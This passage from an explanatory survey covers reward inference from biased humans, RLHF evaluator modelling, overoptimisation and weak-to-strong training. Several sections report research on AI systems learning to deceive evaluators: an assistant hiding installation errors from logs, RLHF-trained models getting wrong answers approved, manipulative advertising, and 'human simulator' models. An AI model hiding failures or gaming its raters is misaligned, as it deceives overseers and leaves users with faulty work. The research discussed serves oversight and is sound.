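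They also simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, such as optimism, short-sightedness and overestimating one's control over events. The tests used 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions each. When the system had the correct model of the person, it learned more about what they wanted from irrational behaviour than from rational behaviour, at some strength of every bias except one based on loss aversion.

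A driving simulation shows how this can happen. The driver had one of four sets of preferences, which the system initially treated as equally likely. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their preferences, so the system learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead also merged, unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they left the road to overtake. Watching this driver gave the system 0.696 nats of information about their preferences, roughly as much as the answer to one yes-or-no question.

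These gains depend on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues treated people with other biases as Boltzmann-rational, the resulting estimates could be worse than the initial guess made without using the behaviour. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength still worked much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. But every simulated person had only one bias, whereas real people have many at once. Chan and colleagues used simulations because checking the inference requires an independent record of what a person wants, which nobody has for real people.

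*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that an observer of yes-or-no decisions can sometimes recover exactly how the decision-maker weighs two kinds of error, even when the decision-maker is not optimal. Suppose a doctor treats patients whenever the chance of illness is above 20%. At exactly 20%, the doctor is indifferent between a 20% chance of missing an illness and an 80% chance of treating someone needlessly, so a missed illness must count as four times as bad as needless treatment. Uncertain cases help the observer locate this threshold more than obvious ones do. The method avoids the general impossibility result by assuming that everything about the goal is known except the balance between the two errors.

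### How accurate the human model must be

No model of a person will be exactly right, and a slightly wrong model can lead to a very wrong inferred goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* for tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to press a pedal. For any dataset and any limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible person within that limit for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

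The proof constructs a person whose behaviour differs from the model's predictions only at the exact actions in the data. For example, people with one rare goal might be a billion times more likely than the model assumes to press the pedal within a tiny range of pressures. If the range is narrow enough, their overall behaviour hardly changes. But an observation within that range is overwhelming evidence for the rare goal, and a system using the standard model will fail to infer it.

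Hong and colleagues consider such people unrealistic, and prove a more reassuring result under an extra condition:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\right]$$

The left side is the average squared difference between the inferred reward parameters $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$. The right side contains the KL divergence between the person's real policy $\pi^*$ and the assumed one $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the situations the person meets. Halving this divergence therefore halves the upper bound on the average squared error in the reward parameters.

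The condition is strong log-concavity, and the constant $c$ measures how strongly it holds. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead them to choose vanilla. The researchers found that even a simple navigation task can violate this condition. They also assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which sets aside the ambiguity in the impossibility theorem.

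Even when the condition holds, the limit may be too high to be useful. For short-sighted people, Hong and colleagues prove that the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. The discount factor $\gamma$ is the share of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one step later. With four actions, a largest reward of 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.99 and a true one of 0.95, the limit is 640 nats. A model that gave a probability of one in a million to everything the person did would diverge by only about 14. The formula is least informative for discount factors close to 1, which describe people who plan far ahead.

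The experiments were more encouraging. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and the system had to infer where the landing pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a model to imitate the players, then mixed it with a near-optimal player in different proportions to produce human models of varying accuracy. More accurate models led to more accurate estimates of the pad's location, and no small error in a model caused a large error in the estimate. But the system only had to infer a single number, and the researchers used the imitation both as the best human model and as a substitute for the real players.

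### Which mismatches are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which errors a model of human choice can contain and still guarantee a usable inferred goal, given unlimited data. If the model assumes people never make mistakes, any error removes the guarantee. If the model is Boltzmann-rational but has the wrong $\beta$, the inferred goal still ranks every policy correctly, provided the true $\beta$ is positive. The ranking is therefore correct if the model uses a $\beta$ of 0.5 when the true value is 2, but this guarantee doesn't cover a person who usually picks what they want less, because their $\beta$ is negative.

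The Boltzmann model also tolerates a much wider range of errors if the system needs only the best policy and not a full ranking. The person only has to take the optimal action more often than any other in every situation. However, this is little help to a system meant to outperform people. If the person's most common choice is always optimal, a system that copies that choice every time is already optimal, so knowing the person's goal cannot improve its performance in that environment. A chess player fails the condition in every position where their most likely move is a mistake, and those are the positions where a superhuman assistant would be useful.

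A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures how far the inferred goal could be from the true one. The distance runs from 0, when both goals rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. If the assumed discount factor or the assumed effects of the person's actions are wrong at all, the distance is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, a value the paper describes as very large.

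A reward that has no effect on behaviour at one discount factor can affect it at another. Suppose a person gains 990 points for entering a room and loses 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later loss counts as 990, so the visit is worth nothing and the person's behaviour shows no sign of these rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95, the loss counts as only 950, so each visit gains 40 points. Increasing both amounts proportionally would make this gain as large as one likes. The same effect occurs on a smaller scale when the discount factors are almost equal.

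Skalse and Abate also criticise how Hong and colleagues measured error. If a reward function consists of tiny numbers, reversing all their signs barely changes the parameters but turns the goal into its opposite. The two sets of results are compatible because Hong and colleagues describe average errors under favourable conditions, while Skalse and Abate describe what can happen across all possible reward functions. Few people have goals like the one in the room example, so the worst case may be rare. Ruling it out requires restricting the goals the system considers without excluding the person's real goal. Skalse and Abate also suggest combining behaviour with other kinds of data and designing systems that allow for the inferred reward being wrong.

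### What a stronger system changes

The impossibility theorem applies however capable the system is. A weak assistant watching a chess player faces the same choice of explanations as a superhuman one. But a wrong explanation can do more damage when the system is more capable, because the guaranteed regret is half the maximum the system could cause, and a more capable system could cause more. Greater ability also makes some of the assumptions behind reward inference less accurate.

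A stronger system sees options that the person did not. If a chess engine finds a forced win twenty moves long and the player does something else, a system that assumes the player had considered the win will infer that they did not want it. Steinhardt and Evans describe the same error when a person is unable to take an action and an observer concludes that they strongly value not taking it. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work showing that wrong assumptions about a person's options can sometimes be catastrophic for reward inference.

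A more capable system may also be able to do things that the person can't. Skalse and Abate (2023) show that when the effects of actions change, a goal inferred with any of the standard models may lead to the wrong behaviour, even if the model of the person is exactly correct. This is a problem for a system that invents new drugs or financial products, because it acts in ways that nobody's past choices were about. Chess engines avoid the problem because their moves have the same effects as a person's.

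Finally, a capable system can influence the choices it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products. Uncertainty about the goal can make this worse. Suppose the system thinks there is a 1% chance that manipulated choices reflect what people really want. Manipulating people into an easily satisfied desire would be worth 1,000 points in that case and nothing otherwise, while honest help is worth 5 points. Manipulation then has an expected value of 10 points, so the system prefers it to honest help.

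To prevent this, the system would need to know which situations reveal a person's wishes and which override them. Again, it would have to assume this, because it could not learn it from behaviour. If its human model were fitted to choices people made before the system existed, the data would not even include examples of the influence the system had to recognise.

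## Correcting human feedback for biases and false beliefs

Preference training infers what people want from their judgements of a system's work. But people can only judge what they think the system did, so if they regularly overlook a flaw, training can reward it. A model of what evaluators notice and believe could in principle correct for this by treating each rating as a judgement of the behaviour the person thought they were rating. The case for such corrections is still mostly theoretical, though experiments with real evaluators have shown that the problem can be large and that evaluators' error rates change during training.

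### How comparisons become a reward model

In RLHF, an evaluator often sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and its training adjusts the scores to fit the evaluator's choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

This is Boltzmann rationality applied to a choice between two answers. It has the same form as the Elo formula, with answers in place of players. Because the reward model is a neural network, it can also score answers nobody has compared.

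If the evaluator sees everything the system did and chooses as the formula describes, unlimited comparisons determine the value of every behaviour, up to a constant that doesn't affect decisions. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem because the formula already assumes how the evaluator errs. The formula allows for random mistakes when comparing similar answers, but not for a false belief that misleads the evaluator every time.

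### Evaluators who see only part of the behaviour

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies evaluators who do not see everything. In one example, an AI assistant is asked to install software, and the evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. When the log is empty, the evaluator cannot tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the error.

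Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 25% chance that an empty log means a hidden failure. With some made-up values, the ratings would be:

| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Evaluator's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded | Success message | 5 | 5 |
| Installation failed, error visible | Error message | −2 | −2 |
| Assistant skipped the installation | Nothing | 0 | −1 |
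| Installation failed, error hidden | Nothing | −4 | −1 |

If half of all attempts succeed, an assistant that leaves errors visible has an average value and an average rating of 1.5. An assistant that hides errors has an average value of only 0.5 but an average rating of 2. Preference training will therefore teach the assistant to hide errors, even though the evaluator considers a hidden failure the worst outcome.

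The evaluator's 25% guess may have been reasonable before training. Once the assistant always hides its errors, every empty log means a hidden failure. An evaluator who knew this would rate empty logs at −4, and hiding errors would no longer benefit the assistant. The evaluator therefore has to update their beliefs as the assistant's behaviour changes.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the assistant can instead produce a detailed log that the evaluator would rather not read. If the evaluator tends to assume that silence means the assistant skipped the work, training favours the detailed log.

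Lang and colleagues prove that if the same behaviour always looks the same to the evaluator, any harm from incomplete observation involves deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. They compare the policy with the best ratings to the policy that is truly best, when neither is best by the other measure. The top-rated policy has a higher average rating but a lower true value, so its rating minus its value is larger. This difference equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The evaluator must therefore overestimate the top-rated policy more than the truly best one, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less even though its work is worse, which is overjustification.

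Lang and colleagues then tested whether modelling the evaluator's beliefs would help, using a synthetic evaluator with known beliefs in four versions of the two examples. Ordinary preference training produced the wrong behaviour in all four, while training that modelled the beliefs produced the best behaviour in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback did not fully determine what the evaluator wanted.

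In the fourth case, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation produced the same log whether or not the assistant had turned off error messages. The ratings were therefore consistent with both an evaluator who disliked errors being hidden and one who was delighted by successful installations with error messages turned off. Even a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs would not be enough to tell the two apart.

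### Reinterpreting feedback through a belief model

In Lang and colleagues' theory, the evaluator assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events. Nobody does this when reading a long program. Lang and Forré instead describe the evaluator as thinking in features, such as whether the program works and whether it has a security flaw. Each feature $\omega$ has a value $R_\omega$ to the evaluator. The true value of a behaviour $\xi$, and the rating the evaluator gives after observing $o$, are

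$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R_\omega \qquad\text{and}\qquad G_O(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega$$

Here $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ is how much of the feature the behaviour really has, and $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ is how much the evaluator believes it has. A human belief model specifies the features, these two functions, and any known limits on the values. The system uses the ratings and the evaluator's beliefs to work out $R$, then applies those values to the features the behaviour really has.

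For example, a reviewer scores two programs that both work and both have a security flaw, but notices the flaw only in program A.

| Program | What the reviewer believes | Reviewer's score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It works but has a flaw | −3 | −3 |
| B | It works | 5 | −3 |

The reviewer's mistake about B helps with the correction, because B's score shows that the reviewer values a working program without a flaw at 5. The score for A then implies that the flaw lowers that value by 8. Since B has the same flaw, its corrected score is −3. This correction works only if the system has information both that B has the flaw and that the reviewer missed it.

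Without program A, the reviewer would never have knowingly scored a flaw, and its value could be anything. Lang and Forré point out that a system could then infer that the reviewer likes security flaws. They define the remaining ambiguity as all the differences between value functions that fit the same ratings. If $\mathcal{E}$ turns feature values into ratings, $\Lambda$ turns them into true values, and $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of feature values considered possible, the ambiguity is

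$$\Lambda(\ker \mathcal{E} \cap \mathcal{V})$$

The kernel, $\ker \mathcal{E}$, contains every change to the feature values that leaves all the ratings the same. Such a change matters only if it alters the true value of some behaviour.

The ambiguity disappears if the real features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of feature combinations the evaluator has believed in at some point. Prior knowledge can fill some gaps. In another example, four stories are enough to learn how much a child likes each of four features, including scariness and moral lessons. Three are enough if we already know that children who like one of these two features dislike the other by the same amount.

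The reviewer therefore generally has to recognise each kind of flaw at least once, but does not have to notice every instance of it. This is much easier than checking all of a superhuman system's work. The reviewer may still be unable to do it if the system can produce kinds of flaw that no reviewer has ever recognised.

### Borrowing the features from an AI model

Nobody has a complete list of the features a reviewer cares about, so Lang and Forré ask when a substitute would be good enough. One belief model covers another if, whatever the reviewer values, it can reproduce both the ratings and the true values. A covering model that leaves no ambiguity leads to the correct values, even if its features differ from the reviewer's.

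A more detailed model is more likely to cover the reviewer's real one, but it also tends to leave more ambiguity. Suppose the reviewer treats all security flaws alike, while the substitute has a separate feature for each of twenty types. The substitute can represent the reviewer by giving all twenty features the same value. But unless the system knows that the values are equal, the reviewer has to recognise every type at least once.

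Lang and Forré propose using the internal state of a large AI model as the substitute. When the model reads a program, its internal state is a long list of numbers, and earlier research found that weighted sums of these numbers correspond to many human concepts. Their method trains a linear probe, which is also a weighted sum, to predict the reviewer's ratings from the internal state of a model that understands the work only as well as the reviewer does. It then applies the same probe to a more capable model that reads the full record, so that the resulting ratings combine the reviewer's values with the capable model's knowledge of the facts.

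It is hard to make a model understand the work only as well as the reviewer does. If the reviewer lacks only information, developers can limit the model to what the reviewer saw. In the installation example, they would train the reward model on the logs alone, then apply it to full records of what happened. If the reviewer sees everything but does not understand it, Lang and Forré suggest prompting or training the model to think like a human evaluator, or using a copy from earlier in its training.

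Chess research gives some reason to doubt the last two suggestions. Jiao and colleagues' probes worked almost equally well at every rating setting of Maia-2, so a belief model built from Maia-2's internal state might assume that beginners notice threats they actually overlook. Copies of Leela from early in training did not make mistakes like those of human players at a particular level. But Leela learned by playing itself, and a language model trained on human writing might pass through more human-like stages.

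Lang and Forré ran no experiments. They suggest starting with synthetic evaluators whose beliefs the researchers know, so that the theory makes exact predictions. The theory also assumes that the system has an exactly specified covering model. Lang and colleagues had proved for their earlier version of the theory that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause small errors in the inferred values, but only if there is no ambiguity to begin with.

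*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which evaluators' preferences depended on how capable they believed the system to be. For example, a short route along a cliff is better than a long detour for a robot that never slips, but worse for a clumsy one. Someone who overestimates the robot may therefore teach it to take a route it cannot handle. In tests with synthetic evaluators, training usually worked best when the evaluators' beliefs about the system were close to the theory's ideal.

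### Building human biases into training

Some training methods use a model of human bias without trying to correct the bias. They draw on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. People compare outcomes with a reference point, are loss-averse, and care less about each additional gain than the last. A gamble with an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100 is worth $60 on average, but most people would give it up for far less.

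Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method from 2024, applies prospect theory to language models. It learns from single answers labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need comparisons between answers. The outcome for each answer is how much more likely the model is to give it than a reference copy is. KTO values that outcome with a curve like the one in prospect theory.

In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) added people's tendency to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes by changing KTO and two other training methods in two ways. They regularly updated the reference copy to match the model being trained, and they limited how much the change in any one word's probability could affect training.

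The humanline changes were meant to get good results from a fixed collection of answers, which takes less computation than having the model generate new ones throughout training. On instruction-following tasks, models trained in the usual way on newly generated answers had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as models trained on a fixed collection. The humanline changes closed that gap, and for one method, training ran more than six times as fast as with new answers. In mathematics, a model could generate new answers 64 times less often and still reach the same accuracy, about 59%.

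These savings are useful, but the evidence that matching human perception caused them is weak. An AI model, GPT-4.1, judged the instruction-following answers. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference copy, and the correctness of a mathematical answer does not depend on how people perceive probabilities. Liu and colleagues suggest that human perception may still matter because the model reasons in language. They acknowledge assuming that people misjudge the probability of text in the same way as the probability of winning money.

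Even if the psychology is right, matching human perception is a different aim from correcting it. Suppose users overestimate how often an assistant gives brilliant answers. Humanline would train the assistant as if such answers were as common as users think, whereas a method that corrected their bias would use the real frequency. Neither KTO nor humanline checks whether the person who labelled an answer good was right.

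### Why optimisation makes mistakes matter more

Training favors answers that a reward model overrates, so even very rare mistakes can determine the result. Suppose the true quality of answers is spread evenly between 0 and 5, and reviewers judge all but one in a thousand correctly. The exceptions are worthless but contain a trick that makes reviewers rate them 10. A system that generates several answers and submits the one reviewers would rate highest will submit a worthless answer whenever it has generated one with the trick.

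| Answers to choose from | Chance of choosing a trick answer | Average rating | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1% | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 10.0 | 0.0 |

Selecting answers by their ratings improves them at first, but stronger selection makes the answers worse even as their ratings keep rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it by using a large reward model's scores as the true reward, in place of human judgements. As training increased a system's KL divergence from its starting point, the true reward first rose roughly with the square root of that divergence, then levelled off or fell.

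Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how this depends on the amount of feedback. In their model, the largest possible improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence from the original system. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimisation cannot be relied on to help. Extra feedback also has rapidly diminishing returns. In the formula's simplest form, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only 41%.

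They tested the formula by treating the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. Much smaller reward models learned from between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, and each then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward achieved. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so this result doesn't establish the exact shape of the curve, though the formula fitted significantly better for the larger models. The pattern also held when random errors changed about a third of the labels.

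Those errors were random, and the 70-billion-parameter model was right by definition. If a human evaluator always misses a certain flaw, more comparisons only train the reward model to miss it more reliably. Collecting more feedback therefore brings the reward model closer to the evaluator's judgments without correcting the evaluator's systematic errors.

### Approval of wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the difference between what people judged correct and what was correct. They trained two language models, small even for 2024, to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People judged the models' work from before and after preference training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. The researchers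 used readers without a time limit to establish which answers were right, and extensive tests to establish which programs worked.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on ratings for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
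| Programs, with two simple tests as the reward | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, where each question had only two possible answers, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The evaluators weren't being lazy, since on the programming task they spent slightly longer on work produced after training and wrote slightly more tests.

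The programming reward was a simple model of the human evaluators. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly checked programs with a few easy tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' judgements, almost as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49. After training, incorrect programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote, and were harder to read. Using an accurate model of the evaluators as the training target therefore made the problem worse.

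These models are now far out of date, and people with more time or better tools might have made fewer mistakes. The study is still strong evidence that ordinary preference training can make errors harder to spot, because it compared the same models before and after training. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were actually correct, and those models improved at the tasks and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong.

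### Whether a better model of the evaluator would help

The models trained on true correctness show what a perfect correction could achieve. A belief model would remove the problem if the system knew which programs worked and understood that evaluators approve programs they believe work, because the system could then reward the working ones.

In practice, a correction has to estimate what evaluators miss, and the estimate can become outdated as training changes the system's work. If the developers in the programming experiment had measured the evaluators' error rate before training and assumed it would stay the same, they would have expected evaluators to approve about 30 of every 100 wrong programs. After training, evaluators approved 48 of every 100. A model that predicts which flaws people miss might adapt better than a single error rate, but only if it covers the kinds of flaw that become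 common during training.

Correcting one known bias may leave the rest of the problem in place. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, and found overoptimisation there too. Writing longer answers is an easy way to score well, but correcting for length only changed the balance between win rate and KL divergence. It did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse. This is only indirect evidence about belief models, because the correction addressed one feature of the answers and did not model what evaluators believe.

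A belief model also needs another source for the facts the evaluator missed, and Lang and Forré propose using a more capable AI model. Training would then favour work whose flaws the AI overlooks or misrepresents, so the AI's mistakes would replace the evaluator's. This could still be a large improvement if the AI makes fewer mistakes than people do. Lang and Forré acknowledge that a learned value function can look accurate before optimisation and still lead to poor results afterwards.

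Developers could keep a correction up to date by regularly checking a sample of the system's latest work against the truth. Lang and colleagues mention a similar compromise that combines a few expensive ratings from evaluators who see everything with many cheap ones from evaluators who do not. Both require someone who can establish the truth at least occasionally. Otherwise, developers cannot tell whether approval is rising because the system's answers have become more accurate or only more convincing.

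## Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

Correcting an evaluator's ratings requires knowing what the evaluator missed. A more capable model may already have learned this before being trained on any ratings. Weak-to-strong training tries to use that knowledge by training a stronger student model on labels from a less capable supervisor, including the supervisor's mistakes. The hope is that the student will learn from the labels which task to do, then do it better than the supervisor. In experiments it usually does, but how much better depends on the kind of mistakes in the labels, and people supervising a superhuman system may make a kind that reduces the student's advantage.

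### How much of the gap a student recovers

In each test, Burns and colleagues trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They trained a larger model on those labels, then trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. The small model stands in for people and the large one for a superhuman system.

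The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 50%, the student 62% and the model trained on correct answers 80%, the student gains 12 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.4. A PGR of 1 means that the weak labels worked as well as correct ones, and a negative PGR means that the student did worse than its supervisor. The PGR does not show how large the gap is. If the supervisor scores 78%, the student 79% and the model trained on correct answers 80%, the PGR is 0.5, although the student is only one point better than its supervisor.

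The models came from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest. Students beat their supervisors in almost every combination. On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions about subjects such as ethics and common sense, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model roughly as capable as GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. Students did much worse at predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the job of a reward model in RLHF. They recovered about 10% of the gap on that task, and rarely more than 20%. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

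In chess, the student had to find the best move in puzzles from Lichess. The PGR was close to zero with the weakest supervisors and above 0.4 when the student was only a little stronger than its supervisor. For any given supervisor, the PGR fell as the student got larger, whereas it rose on the language questions. Before the experiment, the models had learned from game records of players rated 1800 or higher. Some students with very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model did without any puzzle training.

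Training on correct labels for easy puzzles also had a limited effect. Lichess rates each puzzle by treating every attempt as a game between the puzzle and a player. Models trained on correct solutions to low-rated puzzles improved on average, often on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did no better than before training, or slightly worse. A person who labels only the positions they fully understand may therefore teach a strong model little about the rest.

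These models are long out of date, and their exposure to human-level work may have made their knowledge easier to draw out than a superhuman system's. An image classification experiment partly addresses this objection. AlexNet, an old classifier, labelled images for a newer student model that had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2%, and a student trained on correct labels 74.9%, which gives a PGR of about 0.42. Weak labels can therefore bring out an ability even when the student's earlier training included no examples of it.

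### Letting the student disagree

In ordinary training, the student's target for each question is the supervisor's answer. Burns and colleagues tried a different target, which they called an auxiliary confidence loss:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,s$$

Here $w$ is the probability the supervisor gives to "true", and $s$ is 1 if the student currently leans towards "true" and 0 if it leans towards "false". Suppose the supervisor gives "true" a probability of 30% but the student leans towards "true". With $\alpha = 0.75$, the highest value in the experiments, the target is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75$, or 82.5%. Training then makes the student more confident in its own answer. The value of $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises during the first fifth of training, so the student begins by learning the task from the supervisor.

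With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. When the two models were close in ability, it helped little or did harm. The method used the fact that half the answers in each set were true. The researchers thought it was practical only for tasks with a few possible answers.

Later results were less consistent. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) had GPT-2 supervise a model with 14 billion parameters. The confidence loss raised the PGR from 0.46 to 0.61 on science questions but lowered it from 0.04 to −0.11 on the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ. Encouraging the student to favour its own answers is harmful if it tends to be wrong where it disagrees with the supervisor. Lang and colleagues therefore used other questions with known answers to train the student to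 predict the probability that it can answer a question correctly. Their method uses the student's own label when this probability is above 80%. Otherwise it uses the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. This raised the PGR to 0.65 on the science questions and 0.15 on BoolQ.

Another approach divides a large gap between supervisor and student into smaller ones. The supervisor labels examples for a slightly larger model, which then labels examples for an even larger one. This suits chess, where recovery was best across small gaps. Using two intermediate models helped in chess, especially with the largest students, but helped only slightly on the language questions and not at all in reward modelling. A similar proposal for superhuman AI is for people to align a slightly superhuman model and then use it to help align a more capable one. Any mistakes the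 first model learns could pass to later models.

### Learning the answer or learning the supervisor

A strong model can fit a weaker supervisor's labels by answering the questions correctly or by predicting the supervisor's answers. Both methods give the same result where the supervisor is right, but predicting the supervisor fits the labels better where the supervisor is wrong. Paul Christiano and others have warned that a superhuman model trained on human labels might become a "human simulator", which gives the answer a person would give even when it has the information to do better. If asked whether a million lines of code are safe, it would give the conclusion a human reviewer would reach, and the reviewer would find nothing wrong with that answer.

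A student that perfectly fitted an unlimited number of labels would reproduce its supervisor and have a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues used limited data, but their students still copied some errors. The students' rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, they must give the same wrong answer on at least 10%.

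When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell, even during the first pass through the training data. Stopping training at the peak would have raised the PGR by about 0.05 in reward modelling and 0.15 on the language questions, but finding the peak requires the correct answers.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, although they should be better able to reproduce them. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human supervisors, whose errors may be easier to copy than the errors in these experiments. A language model learns from human writing, so a superhuman one will probably be very good at predicting what people think, whereas nothing in GPT-4's training specifically taught it to predict the mistakes of a much smaller model.

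To test an extreme version of this, the researchers added a sentence to each question that gave the supervisor's opinion. This made the supervisor trivial to copy, and the average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046. A real student would not be given the supervisor's label with the question, but a model that knows what people believe about a subject could often work it out.

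They also compared supervisors that were equally accurate but made different kinds of errors. One supervisor used only part of the information available to the student, so the student could reproduce its errors almost exactly and barely improved on it. Another made random errors, and the student became much more accurate than the labels it was trained on. A supervisor's error rate is therefore a poor guide to how useful its labels will be.

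The student's internal state may still encode the right answers when its outputs copy the supervisor's errors. On some of the language questions, Burns and colleagues used correct answers to train a probe that predicts the right answer from the model's internal state. The probe was right 72% of the time before the model had trained on weak labels and 78% afterwards, compared with 82% for a model trained entirely on correct answers. It was also noticeably more accurate than the weakly trained student's own answers. Training on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to extract from the model's internal state, at least with a probe trained on correct answers.

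### Which errors the student inherits

Suppose a student can only draw straight lines, and its supervisor's labels follow the true line except for a slight tilt and some wiggles. The line that best fits the labels will be tilted but have no wiggles. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study this effect mathematically. For a student that finds the best fit using a fixed set of features, with unlimited weak labels, the average squared error is

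$$A + \|Pe\|^2$$

where $e$ is the supervisor's error, $Pe$ is the part of that error the student can represent, and $A$ is the error the student would make even with correct labels. The supervisor's own error is $\|e\|^2$, which includes the part the student cannot represent. Two equally accurate supervisors can therefore produce students of very different quality.

The formula does not cover training a whole language model, which also changes the features. But it suggests why greater ability could be a disadvantage here. With enough labels, a model that can represent anything a person might mistakenly believe would reproduce all of the person's systematic errors.

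Sharing a supervisor's errors is different from being able to predict them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much more often models made the same mistakes than would be expected from their accuracy. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the stronger model gained more from training when its initial errors were less like its supervisor's. The correlation between error similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models.

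Students also learned facts from their supervisors. Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the supervisor answered correctly but a student trained on correct answers got wrong. Students trained on the supervisor's labels answered 42.2% of these questions correctly. The performance gap recovered (PGR) formula uses the accuracy of the student trained on correct answers as its ceiling, so that ceiling is not a true upper limit. Training on correct answers raised average accuracy by 11.2 points, while combining everything that either the supervisor or that student got right would have raised it by 14.1.

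This is encouraging for human supervisors if people and AI systems tend to make different mistakes. But a superhuman model could predict a human mistake perfectly without making it, so the result does not remove the human-simulator problem. The result is less encouraging for plans to use AI models as supervisors, because Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models and found that the errors of more capable models were more alike.

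### Modelling the supervisor's errors

When a student and its supervisor disagree, the student should give way if the supervisor is reliable enough. Suppose the student gives the answer "true" a probability $p$ and the supervisor labels it "false". If the supervisor is wrong with probability $e$, whichever answer is correct, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{p\,e}{p\,e + (1-p)(1-e)}$$

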